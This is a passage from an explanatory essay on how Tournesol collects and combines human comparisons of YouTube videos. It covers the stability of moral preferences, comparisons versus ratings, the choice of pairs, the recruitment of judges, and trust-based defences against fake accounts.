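| Reasonably reliable and fairly entertaining | 5 | 4 |
| Extremely reliable but dull | 10 | 0 |

If a hilarious video scores 10 for entertainment and 0 for reliability, a middle one scores 4 and 5, and a dull one scores 0 and 10, someone might well want the middle video to come first. No fixed weight on reliability can put it there. If a point of entertainment counts as 1 and a point of reliability counts as w, the totals are 10, 4 + 5w and 10w. The middle video beats the hilarious one only if w is above 1.2, and beats the dull one only if w is below 0.8. A curve that makes later points of reliability count for less could put it first. If the first five points of reliability were worth 9 in total and the next five only 1, the totals would be 10, 13 and 10.

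Finding the right curve for each criterion was still an open problem in 2021. The team planned to compare the answers to the default question with the results of different ways of combining the optional criteria, taking judges' expertise into account. This is a sensible start, but it partly treats the default answers as correct. The team had hoped that several criteria together would give a more reliable judgment of what to recommend, but a formula fitted to the default answers would also reproduce their mistakes.

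### Whether people repeat their moral choices

Choosing good wording assumes that judges already have a view. If Nadia would answer differently next Tuesday, her answer may reflect her mood more than her values. The best evidence on this comes from studies that asked for pairwise judgments about hypothetical kidney transplants, a very different subject from YouTube videos.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online participants pairs of invented patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize them. The larger of the two studies analysed responses from 52 people.

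In one repeated pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they gave the other answer about 10–18% of the time on average across the two studies. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. These rates are higher than they may look, because the maximum is 50%, even for someone answering at random.

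The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between days comes from training on so few answers, since even models trained on made-up answers that followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

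Participants changed their answers mainly when the choice was close. The smaller the difference a fitted model estimated between two patients, the more often people switched. This makes switches less of a problem for a ranking, because a scoring model can treat them as a sign that two items deserve similar scores, and random switches average out over many comparisons. But the average Tournesol contributor had made only about 20 comparisons by August 2023, which is not many to average over. Answers about videos could also be less stable, because a judge has to remember two whole videos, while the kidney participants had five facts per patient on the screen.

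### What a choice leaves out

Even when people are consistent, their choices don't show their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to make three choices about which patient should get a kidney and to explain their reasoning in interviews. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but didn't distinguish between one dependent and two. Others started to count time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought a patient's life was in more danger.

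People also favored the same patient for different reasons. Some cared about waiting time because it suggested urgency, others because a longer wait meant more suffering or because it was fair to respect the queue. Four participants changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty about their choices. With only 20 participants, these proportions are rough. The researchers also picked two of the three pairs because people in earlier research had often wavered over them.

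Keswani and colleagues mainly criticize models that give every detail a fixed weight and add up the results. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Tournesol's individual scores, because the software scores each video directly, without needing Nadia's reasons for preferring it. But this method assumes that one number per video can account for all of her choices on a criterion, and some sensible ways of choosing violate that assumption.

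One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Y would gain 17 and has one, and Z would gain 14 and has two. The participant would choose Y over X and Z over Y, because in both cases the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they would choose X over Z, because those two are six years apart. No set of scores for the three patients can match all three choices. A judge who puts reliability first, but goes by clarity when two videos seem about equally reliable, could make circular choices in the same way.

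### Looking for considered judgments

Tournesol's team expected that many judges would not think through the side effects of promoting a video to a large audience. The team wanted to give more weight to judges' volitions, meaning what they would like to want, than to their immediate preferences. For example, someone who can't resist celebrity gossip might prefer not to care about it, so their volition would count against a gossip video they had just enjoyed.

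The site measured response times and recorded how each judge moved the slider. In 2021 the team said they hoped to begin studying this data for signs of reflection. They presumably reasoned that someone who drags the slider to one end in two seconds hasn't thought very hard, while someone who moves it back and forth may be weighing the two videos.

The effort to separate volitions from ordinary preferences doesn't seem to have led to a working method. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022; later version September 2024) describes the software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. Its inputs are a list of trusted users, users' vouches for one another, their comparisons and their privacy choices. They don't include response times, slider movements or the confidence ratings from 0 to 3 that judges could attach to their answers in 2021. The project may have continued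 the work elsewhere, but it doesn't appear to have published a demonstration of such a method.

Response times may also be a poor sign of reflection. Researchers who use them to learn from comparisons usually treat them as a measure of preference strength. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, take a quick answer to mean a strong preference and a slow one to mean a weak preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence about two options until it favors one by enough to decide. That tends to happen sooner when the difference between the options is bigger.

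The kidney data fit this interpretation. For all three controversial pairs in the larger study, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer. With the two patients described earlier, they took an average of 13.7 seconds for an unusual answer and 9.1 for a usual one. Boerstler and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that a platform giving extra weight to slow answers could favor the ones people are least likely to repeat. Fast answers can also be thoughtful, since an epidemiologist who has been thinking about vaccines for years may need only two seconds to choose between two videos about them.

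Asking people to explain their answers, or asking them again a week later, would be a more direct way to get considered judgments. Keswani and colleagues suggest that discussion could be worthwhile when it leads to a better picture of people's final views. But these methods would make each comparison more expensive, and comparisons are already scarce.

### Whether preferences justify a recommendation

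Even if a platform collected considered judgments, it would need a reason to think that following them benefits anyone. The usual reason for trusting a recommender is that it estimates what users prefer, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this justification is defective. It depends on inferring what people prefer from what they choose, and what is good for them from what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck find that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and say it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. It is therefore doubtful whether recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

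Considered judgments strengthen the first link. When Nadia states an opinion, nobody has to guess it from her clicks, although the kidney studies show that her answer may not be stable. Considered judgments do less for the second link, because people can think carefully and still be wrong about what is good for them.

The recommender may also have shaped people's thinking. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can influence who people are as well as what they do. Someone who has spent five years watching one channel's health advice may endorse it after long reflection, but most of what they know about the subject came from that channel. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from flourishing through a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. On this view,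 reflection matters, but people also need real alternatives, the freedom to leave and a say in how the system works.

Khosrowi and Beck's criticism therefore still applies to considered answers about what Nadia likes or what was worth her time. It has less force against reliability scores, because these depend on the judges' ability to recognize a reliable video rather than on a theory of welfare.

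The question about wide recommendation needs a different defence. When Nadia says that more people should see the painkiller lecture, she is judging what is good for strangers. Her opinion is more worth hearing because she has thought about it, but that doesn't give her the right to decide what those strangers see. Tournesol has to justify its scores more like the result of a vote, by showing who took part and how much influence each person had.

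## Choosing comparisons or ratings, and which pairs to show

A site could have asked Nadia to rate the painkiller lecture out of ten or click a thumbs-up, and she would have needed to watch only one video. Anyone who collects judgments for a recommender therefore needs a reason to ask for comparisons instead. They also have to decide which pairs to show, because even a small library contains too many pairs for people to compare them all.

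### The case for each

The main problem with ratings is that each person uses the scale in their own way. Tournesol's founders considered a Likert scale, where people pick one of a few labelled points such as "agree" or "strongly agree". According to their 2021 paper, *Tournesol*, they worried that contributors would overuse the extreme points and interpret the same point differently. For example, a mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous people might get a lower reliability score than a video on another subject whose reviewers were easier to please.

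A comparison removes much of this problem, since a harsh judge is harsh about both videos. But judges also differ in how strongly they express a preference, and the platform has to correct for that when it combines their scores.

Ratings also bunch at the top. If Nadia gives ten out of ten to every video she admires, her ratings don't show which she admires most, so they can't help a recommender choose among them when it has room for only a dozen. Fageot and colleagues use climate change as an example. Judging which of two good explainers deserves more recommendations is harder, and more informative, than rating a denialist video as harmful and a climate expert's talk as reliable, which takes little effort.

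The main argument for ratings is their quantity. A rating takes one click and concerns one item, so people give many more ratings than comparisons, and most platforms already have them in bulk. Comparing requires keeping two items in mind at once, which puts some people off.

### Speed and accuracy in crowd work

A judge's ratings of two items also show which one the judge prefers, so two ratings might seem more useful than one comparison. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to make comparisons or give numbers. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

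| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising tag lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
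| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

In the top five rows, the error is the share of wrong answers. Tag lines and search results have no right answer, so their error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

Comparisons were faster than numerical answers in all seven tasks and had lower error in six. People evidently don't compare two circles by estimating each area and subtracting. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time, and the rankings based on comparisons were closer to the truth every time. For distances between cities, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with numerical answers.

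They also proved that, as people give more answers, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate for both formats. The better format is therefore the one with less noise in each answer, largely regardless of the number of items.

These tasks suit comparisons unusually well because a worker can take in two circles at a glance. A worker would need much longer to compare two forty-minute lectures, so the speed advantage may not hold for video.

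### Hidden thresholds

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to prefer comparisons. In its model, every item has a true score between 0 and 1 that everyone agrees on, and each person gives a thumbs-up to the items above a personal threshold. A lenient person might have a threshold of 0.2 and a strict one 0.9. A person's ratings show which of two items is better only if the person's threshold falls between the two scores.

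If two good videos have scores of 0.80 and 0.81, and people's thresholds for liking a video are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one person in 100 will like the better video and not the other. A platform that asks for ratings would need to ask 100 people on average to learn which video is better, but it could learn this from a single comparison by anyone. It also can't identify the people whose ratings would differ in advance, because it only learns someone's threshold by asking them for ratings.

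Villemaud and colleagues prove that ranking n items nearly perfectly from ratings takes a number of people proportional to n². Sorting the items by comparisons takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, which grows much more slowly. About n log n ratings are enough for a rough ranking that places items within a fixed distance of their true ranks. A finer rating scale also reduces the number of people needed, but only by a fixed factor. A five-star scale gives each person four thresholds instead of one, so the platform needs about a quarter as many people.

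The model leaves out noise and disagreement, both of which are common in real people's judgments. The paper also isn't independent support for Tournesol's choice, because two of its three authors worked on Fageot and colleagues' paper, where Villemaud lists the Tournesol association as an affiliation. The proof is valid regardless of who wrote it, but its relevance depends on how closely real raters resemble the ones in the model.

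*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018), however, seems to favor ratings. It shows that numerical scores contain useful information beyond the order they imply, even if every judge distorts the scale in an unknown way, as long as each judge gives better items higher numbers.

Imagine two reviewers who each score one of two papers, with chance deciding who gets which. The lenient reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the worse one 8. The strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is no better than tossing a coin, because the lenient reviewer's paper always wins. But the gap between the two scores is 7 when the lenient reviewer has the better paper, and only 4 when they have the worse one. Wang and Shah's method uses this by choosing the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap, for example:

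probability = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))

When the scores differ by 7, the method chooses the higher-scoring paper 94% of the time, and that paper is the better one. When they differ by 4, it chooses the higher-scoring paper 90% of the time, although that paper is the worse one. Overall, it finds the better paper 51.9% of the time, slightly more often than a coin flip would.

Fageot and colleagues cite Wang and Shah's paper as the only work they know of that argues against comparisons, but Wang and Shah make a narrower claim. They compare using judges' scores with using only the order of those same scores. They don't test whether judges' time is better spent on ratings or on comparisons. The advantage of using scores in their simulated rankings also shrank as the number of items grew, and they say they were motivated by careful evaluation such as peer review, where people don't rush as they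 do in crowd work. For a platform like Tournesol, their result is mainly a reason to keep any numbers judges give with a comparison, such as the position of a slider.

### Collecting both

Ratings take less effort to collect than comparisons but give less detail, so a platform might do best with some of each. It would then need a model that combines both into a single set of scores. Fageot and colleagues propose SCoRa, short for Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings. It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose score is the threshold for approval, and it learns that threshold from the data.

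If θ(a) is the score of item a, and θ(0) is the threshold, then:

- the answer to a comparison of a and b depends on θ(a) − θ(b)
- the rating of a depends on θ(a) − θ(0)

With a threshold of 0.5, a thumbs-up for a video that scores 1.2 works like a win over a video that scores 0.5. Ratings separate the best items poorly because videos that score 5 and 6, for example, would both beat the threshold nearly every time. Comparing them directly would help tell them apart.

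The researchers tested SCoRa on simulated data. They gave 100 items true scores and generated a simulated judge's noisy answers from those scores. They kept the judge's total effort fixed, varied how much of it went to comparisons, and checked how closely the scores SCoRa recovered matched the true ones.

In the first experiment, ratings and comparisons cost the same, and items and pairs were chosen at random. Accuracy rose with the budget in much the same way whether the judge gave only ratings, only comparisons or half of each. Comparisons alone were very slightly more accurate, so mixing the two brought no gain.

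The researchers then made the simulation more like a recommender's situation:

- **Top items counted for more.** Each item's weight in the accuracy measure was e raised to the power of its true score.
- **Ratings guided the choice of pairs.** The judge used up the rating budget first, which gave rough scores, and the program then favored pairs of items with high rough scores. It was about 55 times as likely to pick two items with rough scores of 2 as two items with rough scores of 0.
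- **Comparisons cost more.** A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- **A few items stood out.** The true scores came from a distribution that produces occasional extreme values.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 units, a comparison costs 8 units and a rating costs 1. Spending half the budget on each buys 625 comparisons and 5,000 ratings. Spending it all on one type buys either 1,250 comparisons or 10,000 ratings.

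Under these conditions, combining comparisons and ratings worked better than using either alone. The gain was largest at a budget of 100,000 units, in an experiment where the model was also given each item's cluster (one of five), much as a platform might have topic labels for its videos. The weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with one type of judgment to over 0.9 with both. The exact mixture hardly mattered, since the correlation stayed close to 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

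Gains this large are unlikely in practice. An even split of 100,000 units means 50,000 ratings of 100 items, so the same judge would rate each item 500 times. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting even several independent ratings of one item from one person seems unrealistic. The weights also rise steeply with the true score. An item with a score of 20 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 10, so a few outstanding items can determine nearly the whole result.

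Some of the gain may also come from choosing pairs well, which the comparisons-only judge couldn't do without ratings. To test this, the researchers ran a further experiment in which early comparisons could guide later ones. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, with a roughly even split between ratings and comparisons, but the benefit of mixing was smaller. So rating widely and then comparing the best looks sound, though the size of the benefit for human judges is unknown.

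### The cost of watching both videos

Fageot and colleagues chose the relative effort values of 3 and 8 themselves, and Shah and colleagues' workers found comparisons quicker than ratings. With long videos, watching takes most of the time. If Nadia has to watch two unfamiliar 20-minute videos to compare them, the comparison takes her 40 minutes, while rating one would take 20.

Comparing videos takes less time if a rater compares each new video with ones she has already watched. Her tenth video may take 20 minutes to watch, but she can then compare it with each of the previous nine in a few seconds. Ten videos make 45 possible pairs. It would therefore make sense for a platform to ask for a rating and one or two comparisons as soon as someone finishes a video.

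However, this relies on memory. A judge who saw the other video a month ago compares a fresh impression with a faded one, and may favor whichever video was more memorable.

### Buttons, sliders, ties and confidence

Comparisons can be coarse or fine, and the simplest format has two buttons. Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021), in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, used it to ask 4,091 paid workers which of two people in photographs was older, and collected 250,249 answers in six hours. They left out a "no answer" button, partly because malicious workers might abuse it and some scoring methods can't handle it.

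If Nadia thinks two videos are equally good but has only two buttons, she has to pick one at random, and the platform can't distinguish her pick from a real preference. Over many answers, the random picks would balance out and show that the videos are close. But Tournesol had only about ten comparisons per video in August 2023, so it rarely gets many answers about the same pair. A "tie" button records in a single answer that she finds the videos equally good.

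The scoring model then needs an assumption about how often ties happen. In its simulations, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) assumes that two equally good items tie a third of the time, and that ties get rarer as the gap between the items grows.

A slider allows ties and records how strong a preference is. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations, continuous answers on budgets of 500 to 1,500 units were about as accurate as binary answers on budgets of 5,000 to 20,000. These budgets aren't directly comparable, because each continuous comparison used 3 units and each binary one used 8. But 1,000 units still covers at most 333 continuous comparisons, while 10,000 covers up to 1,250 binary ones, so the lower number of units per comparison explains only part of the difference in budget.

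The paper warns that continuous answers may be more sensitive to noise in practice. A simulated judge places the slider exactly where the scoring model predicts, but Nadia may have no particular reason to stop at 80 instead of 70. Sliders also partly bring back the problem of each judge using a private scale, since one judge's 80 may be another's 95.

Confidence is different from strength of preference. Nadia may be certain that two videos are equally good, or she may think one is far better but suspect that she has misunderstood the other. Tournesol's original software used contributors' confidence ratings to calculate their individual scores and how much those scores influenced the global score. Its later software does not use the confidence ratings. Stated confidence helps only if people who feel sure are more often right, and weighting by it would give more influence to anyone who always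 claims to be certain.

For a volunteer site with few judgments per video, a slider is probably best, because volunteers can express a tie, a slight preference or a strong one with a single movement. Two buttons make more sense for paid workers who answer quickly and in large numbers.

### Why the comparisons have to link up

The scores depend on which pairs people compare, whatever the format. We can see why by drawing each video as a point and joining two points with a line if a judge has compared those videos.

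```
    Vaccine videos            Chess videos

      A ----- B                D ----- E
       \     /                  \     /
        \   /                    \   /
          C                        F
```

Suppose that raters have compared vaccine videos A, B and C with each other, and chess videos D, E and F with each other, but have never compared a vaccine video with a chess video. Suppose also that scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the comparisons within each group. Adding 10 to all three chess scores would fit equally well, because the differences between them stay the same. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons whether the best chess video is better than the worst vaccine video.

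Some scoring models, including SCoRa, assume in advance that scores lie around a common centre. These models always produce a single ranking, but in this case the order between the two groups would come from that assumption rather than from anyone's judgments.

Comparing C with D would join the groups, but how the two groups' scores compare would then depend on one answer. Shah and colleagues worked out how the pattern of comparisons affects the error in the scores. The error is large when judges compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, or when a single comparison links two dense groups. Comparing every possible pair keeps the error low, but so do some patterns with far fewer pairs, such as comparing every item with one common reference item, or comparing each item with a few others spread widely enough that no group is nearly cut off.

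For a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items under the good patterns. Under a chain or a single link, it grows in the worst case at least as fast as the cube. Three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 140 workers, tested five patterns. Comparing all pairs worked best and the chain worked worst, which broadly agrees with the theory.

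The success of the common reference item suggests another advantage of ratings. In SCoRa, rating a video amounts to comparing it with the imaginary item at the threshold, so a judge's ratings link all the videos they have rated, even those on unrelated topics such as vaccines and chess.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov chose random pairs from 9,150 photographs, making sure that the comparisons connected all the photographs. The Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores, did well at finding the oldest people. It scored 0.859 on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.490 for a random order. When the researchers restricted the pairs to one ten-year age band at a time, the model did worse than a random order in four of the six bands.

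The paper attributes the result to both missing links and the difficulty of comparing people of similar ages. The difficulty probably mattered more because, by a rough calculation, each photograph still had about ten comparisons within its own band, which is normally enough for random comparisons to connect a set of that size.

### How the number of comparisons grows

Linking n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison can attach only one new item to the rest. Working out their full order takes more. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) points out that with randomly chosen pairs the number needed is proportional to n², even if the judges never make a mistake. This is because two items next to each other in the ranking can only be ordered by comparing them directly, and random choice takes a long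 time to cover all those pairs. A sorting method that uses each answer to choose the next pair needs only about n log n comparisons.

| Items | Fewest comparisons that link them | n log n (base 2) | All possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | 664 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 9,966 | 499,500 |
| 27,000 | 26,999 | about 397,000 | about 364 million |

The n log n column shows roughly how many comparisons sorting takes, though the exact number depends on the sorting method. By August 2023, Tournesol had 137,000 comparisons and 27,000 videos. That could have been enough comparisons to link the videos, but sorting them all would have taken considerably more, even if every judge had agreed.

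A recommender can work with approximate scores, which take fewer comparisons to estimate than an exact order that separates the 14,000th video from the 14,001st. Shah and colleagues' results imply that, with a good pattern of pairs, the number of comparisons only has to grow in proportion to the number of items to keep the average squared error per item the same. An exact order is harder to find because a larger collection packs more items into the same range of scores, so neighbours are closer together.

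### Using earlier answers to choose the next pair

Active selection means choosing pairs based on earlier answers. Maystre and Grossglauser studied Quicksort, a well-known sorting method. It picks one item at random as a reference, and the judge compares every other item with it, which divides them into a better pile and a worse pile. The method repeats this within each pile until no pile has more than one item. This saves effort because if A beat the reference item and B lost to it, nobody has to compare A with B.

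A single wrong answer can therefore put an item in the wrong pile for the rest of the sort. But Maystre and Grossglauser proved that if answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and items are, on average, evenly spaced, one sort still takes about n log n comparisons and leaves the average item within a fixed number of places of its true rank, however many items there are. Sorting repeatedly and combining the results can fix most of the remaining errors. On three datasets, repeated sorting did as well as more complicated ways of choosing pairs and much better than random choice, with far less computation.

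Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos looked for the best method on a small budget, again using 100 simulated items. They borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results so far. Their best version favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. It scores each pair by multiplying the two items' estimated chances of winning. An even match scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a match with a 90% favourite scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the even match should be more informative.

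Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform the Swiss method. The Swiss method used far fewer, though the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving about 550 in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in another.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried Quicksort, but left it out of their charts because it did so badly. The poor results may reflect how they scored the items more than how Quicksort chose the pairs. They counted wins after each sort, but Quicksort compares some items much more often than others, so an ordinary item can collect many wins just because it was the one that others were compared against.

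All these methods assume that the platform can ask about any pair and get an answer. That is reasonable for photographs, but a volunteer who has seen neither video may leave. A video platform would have to choose pairs from the videos each judge already knows, which is probably a short list for the average Tournesol contributor.

### When judges choose their own videos

Tournesol lets contributors select both videos in a comparison, so they don't have to watch anything they wouldn't have watched anyway. But their viewing habits then determine which videos get judged and who judges them.

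People find many of the videos they watch through YouTube's recommender, so a video that YouTube never promotes is less likely to be compared on Tournesol, however good it is. The dataset may therefore inherit some of the engagement-based selection that the project is meant to correct.

A video's fans are also more likely than other people to have watched it. If ten chess fans would rate an hour-long chess video 8 and 90 other judges would rate it 4, the average across all 100 would be 4.4. But if only the fans watch it, the average rating would be 8. Recruiting more fans would make that 8 look more certain but wouldn't make it more representative.

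Judges can also pick pairs to favor a particular result. Someone who wants to promote a channel might repeatedly compare its videos with ones they consider terrible. The Bradley-Terry model limits the effect, because beating a weak video raises a score less than beating a strong one, but it doesn't account for the judge avoiding every pair the channel might have lost.

No published study seems to have measured how much these habits distort Tournesol's scores. The project could measure this by asking a random sample of judges to watch and compare a random sample of videos, then checking whether the resulting scores differ from those based on self-chosen pairs. The same videos could be common reference items linking groups of judges with different interests. But the judges would have to spend hours on videos they hadn't chosen, and the project would probably have to pay them.

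## Recruiting judges and guarding against fake accounts

A project can recruit judges by paying people to watch videos they didn't choose, accepting volunteers, hiring crowd workers on a site such as Mechanical Turk, asking experts, or drawing a panel by lot, as courts do with juries. The choice affects how many comparisons the project can afford, whose values they reflect and how easily someone can rig them.

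| | Cost | Representativeness | Exposure to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers** | Low | Poor; people who already like the project join | High on an open site, where anyone can create several accounts |
| **Paid crowd workers** | Wages for viewing time as well as for answers | Uneven; the project can set quotas, but only among people who do online piecework | Moderate; workers may rush or use several accounts, but they don't choose what they judge |
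| **Experts** | High, and few are available | Poor for questions of value | Low for fake accounts, but pressure on a few people can matter |
| **Randomly drawn panel** | High; the project has to find, persuade and pay people | Best, though many people decline | Low; an attacker can't join at will, but could lobby members whose names leak |

A small project would rely on volunteers because paying judges is expensive. If judges earn $15 an hour, videos last 20 minutes and each newly watched video yields two comparisons, each comparison costs roughly $2.50. At that rate, a dataset as large as Tournesol's was in August 2023 would cost over $340,000. Paying a panel only to check the volunteers' judgments would cost much less. If each of 500 videos appeared in ten comparisons, the panel would make 2,500 comparisons, which would cost about $6,250 plus recruitment.

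Paying judges doesn't guarantee a cross-section of the public either. Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, for example, had a skewed sample of crowd workers. Choosing judges by lot works better because the organizers decide whom to invite and can keep inviting people until the panel matches the population on age, sex or education. But people who accept probably have more free time and more interest in the subject than those who decline.

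### Who contributes to Tournesol

*Tournesol*, the project's 2021 paper, reports that a few very active people did most of the judging on the Tournesol site, while most supplied very few ratings. Hoang and colleagues still listed low activity as a key limitation in September 2024. By then the site had over 190,000 comparisons from over 10,000 active users, or about 19 each, an average that had hardly changed since 2023.

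Someone who makes thousands of comparisons can't outvote everyone else on a particular video, because each judge has at most one full vote on it. But very active judges largely determine which videos have scores. They also influence how everyone else's answers are interpreted. Among the judges the software rates as at least slightly trustworthy, the 100 who have compared the most videos serve as the reference group for putting all judges' scores on a common scale.

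Much less is known about who these people are. In 2021 the team expected young, technology-savvy men to be over-represented, as they are in many online projects, but hadn't measured this. The site invited contributors to give their demographic details, degrees and areas of expertise, partly so the team could study this bias. Three years later, Hoang and colleagues wrote only that they suspected large biases, and the project doesn't appear to have published a demographic breakdown. Its president runs a popular science channel, so many contributors probably liked science videos before they joined.

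One idea for hearing from more people is liquid democracy, which lets people who rarely vote delegate their votes to someone they choose. This could give inactive members some say, but it might also give the best-known contributors even more influence.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

A project that knows its judges' demographics can give more weight to groups with too few judges. Suppose 80 men and 20 women score a video, and the men's average is 4 and the women's is 8. The plain average is 4.8. To represent a population that is half women, the project could count each man as 0.625 of a person and each woman as 2.5, which would give an average of 6.

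Reweighting works if the 20 women resemble other women in what they value. If women who join Tournesol differ from women who don't, perhaps because they are unusually keen on science, reweighting gives their views more weight without making those views more typical. It also can't correct for a characteristic the project never asked about, or represent a group with no judges.

Weighting also makes the average less reliable when a group has few judges. If only two of the 100 judges were women, each would need a weight of 25. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the average would be about as precise as one from eight equally weighted people. A careless answer from either woman could change it a lot.

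The Tournesol team proposed reweighting in 2021, and Hoang and colleagues later suggested using the votes of similar contributors to predict how people who don't take part would have voted. They also warn that attackers would have a reason to claim membership of an under-represented group. In the example with 20 women, a man could roughly quadruple his influence by claiming to be a woman. The software they describe doesn't use demographic data, so this remains a proposal.

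### Giving experts more weight

Reweighting makes the judges more like the public, but the public may be wrong on some questions. The 2021 paper argues that experts should have more voting rights on technical topics such as vaccination and climate change, especially when judging reliability and when misconceptions are widespread.

The paper connects this to a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet studied in the eighteenth century. If 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance. Adding judges helps in the first case and hurts in the second, where a few experts would do better.

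The argument for giving experts extra weight is much stronger for reliability than for Tournesol's default question. An epidemiologist knows more than Nadia about whether a vaccine video is accurate, but has no special authority on whether people should see it instead of a video about housing. Extra weight on the default question would partly favor the epidemiologist's values.

The project also has to establish who is an expert on which topics. Hoang and colleagues suggest that people and institutions could vouch for someone's expertise, and that the project could ask bodies such as Amnesty International or the IPCC (the UN's climate science panel) what their members would recommend. As of September 2024, these were also plans.

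### Why an open platform needs a defence

In a fake-account attack, or Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to gain influence. If every account had an equal vote, someone promoting a conspiracy video could create 500 accounts, judge it better than 500 good videos and outvote all the real judges. Fake accounts are easy to create in bulk, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in one year, according to a figure cited in the 2021 paper.

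A project with a fixed list of participants, such as the food-donation system WeBuildAI, doesn't have this problem. Tournesol lets anyone join, so it needs a way to limit what each person can do with extra accounts. The later *Tournesol* paper, in its 2023 version, considers several existing methods:

- **Proof of work, space or stake.** Participants must spend computing power, set aside storage or hold a digital currency. The paper rejects these methods because they favour richer people, and a very rich attacker could simply pay.
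- **Proof of personhood.** Each human gets exactly one credential. This would be more democratic, but it is notoriously hard to do at scale.

Tournesol instead starts with people whose email addresses make it unlikely that they have many accounts, then lets them vouch for others. Its software uses these vouches to compute a trust score for each account. The trust scores then determine voting rights, which set how much each judge's scores count toward a video's global score.

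### Trusted addresses and vouches

Tournesol trusts an email domain if it seems unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts there. Trusted domains include those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. An employer or university that gives someone an address in effect confirms that they are a real person. Gmail and Proton Mail don't qualify, because anyone can open several accounts with them. Personal domains don't qualify either, because the owner or a hacker could create any number of addresses.

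In the 2023 version, a trusted address gives its owner a starting trust of 0.8, and everyone else starts at 0. The September 2024 version uses 1 instead of 0.8 in the main description, but 0.8 in its simulation settings. The other settings used below are the same in both versions.

Any contributor can then vouch that someone else is a real person who uses only one active account. A vouch passes on part of the voucher's trust:

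trust passed to each person = 0.8 × voucher's trust ÷ (5 + number of people vouched for)

The 0.8 in this formula is a decay factor, which reduces trust at each step away from a trusted address. It is separate from the starting trust, which was also 0.8 in 2023. If a judge with trust 0.8 vouches for one newcomer, the newcomer receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.11. With the higher starting trust of 1, the newcomer would receive about 0.13.

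The 5 represents five imaginary people whom everyone automatically vouches for. Without them, vouching for a second person would halve the trust the first received, so people would have a reason to vouch sparingly. The table shows the effect of including them for a judge with trust 0.8.

| People vouched for | Trust passed to each | Total passed on directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.183 |
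| 5 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
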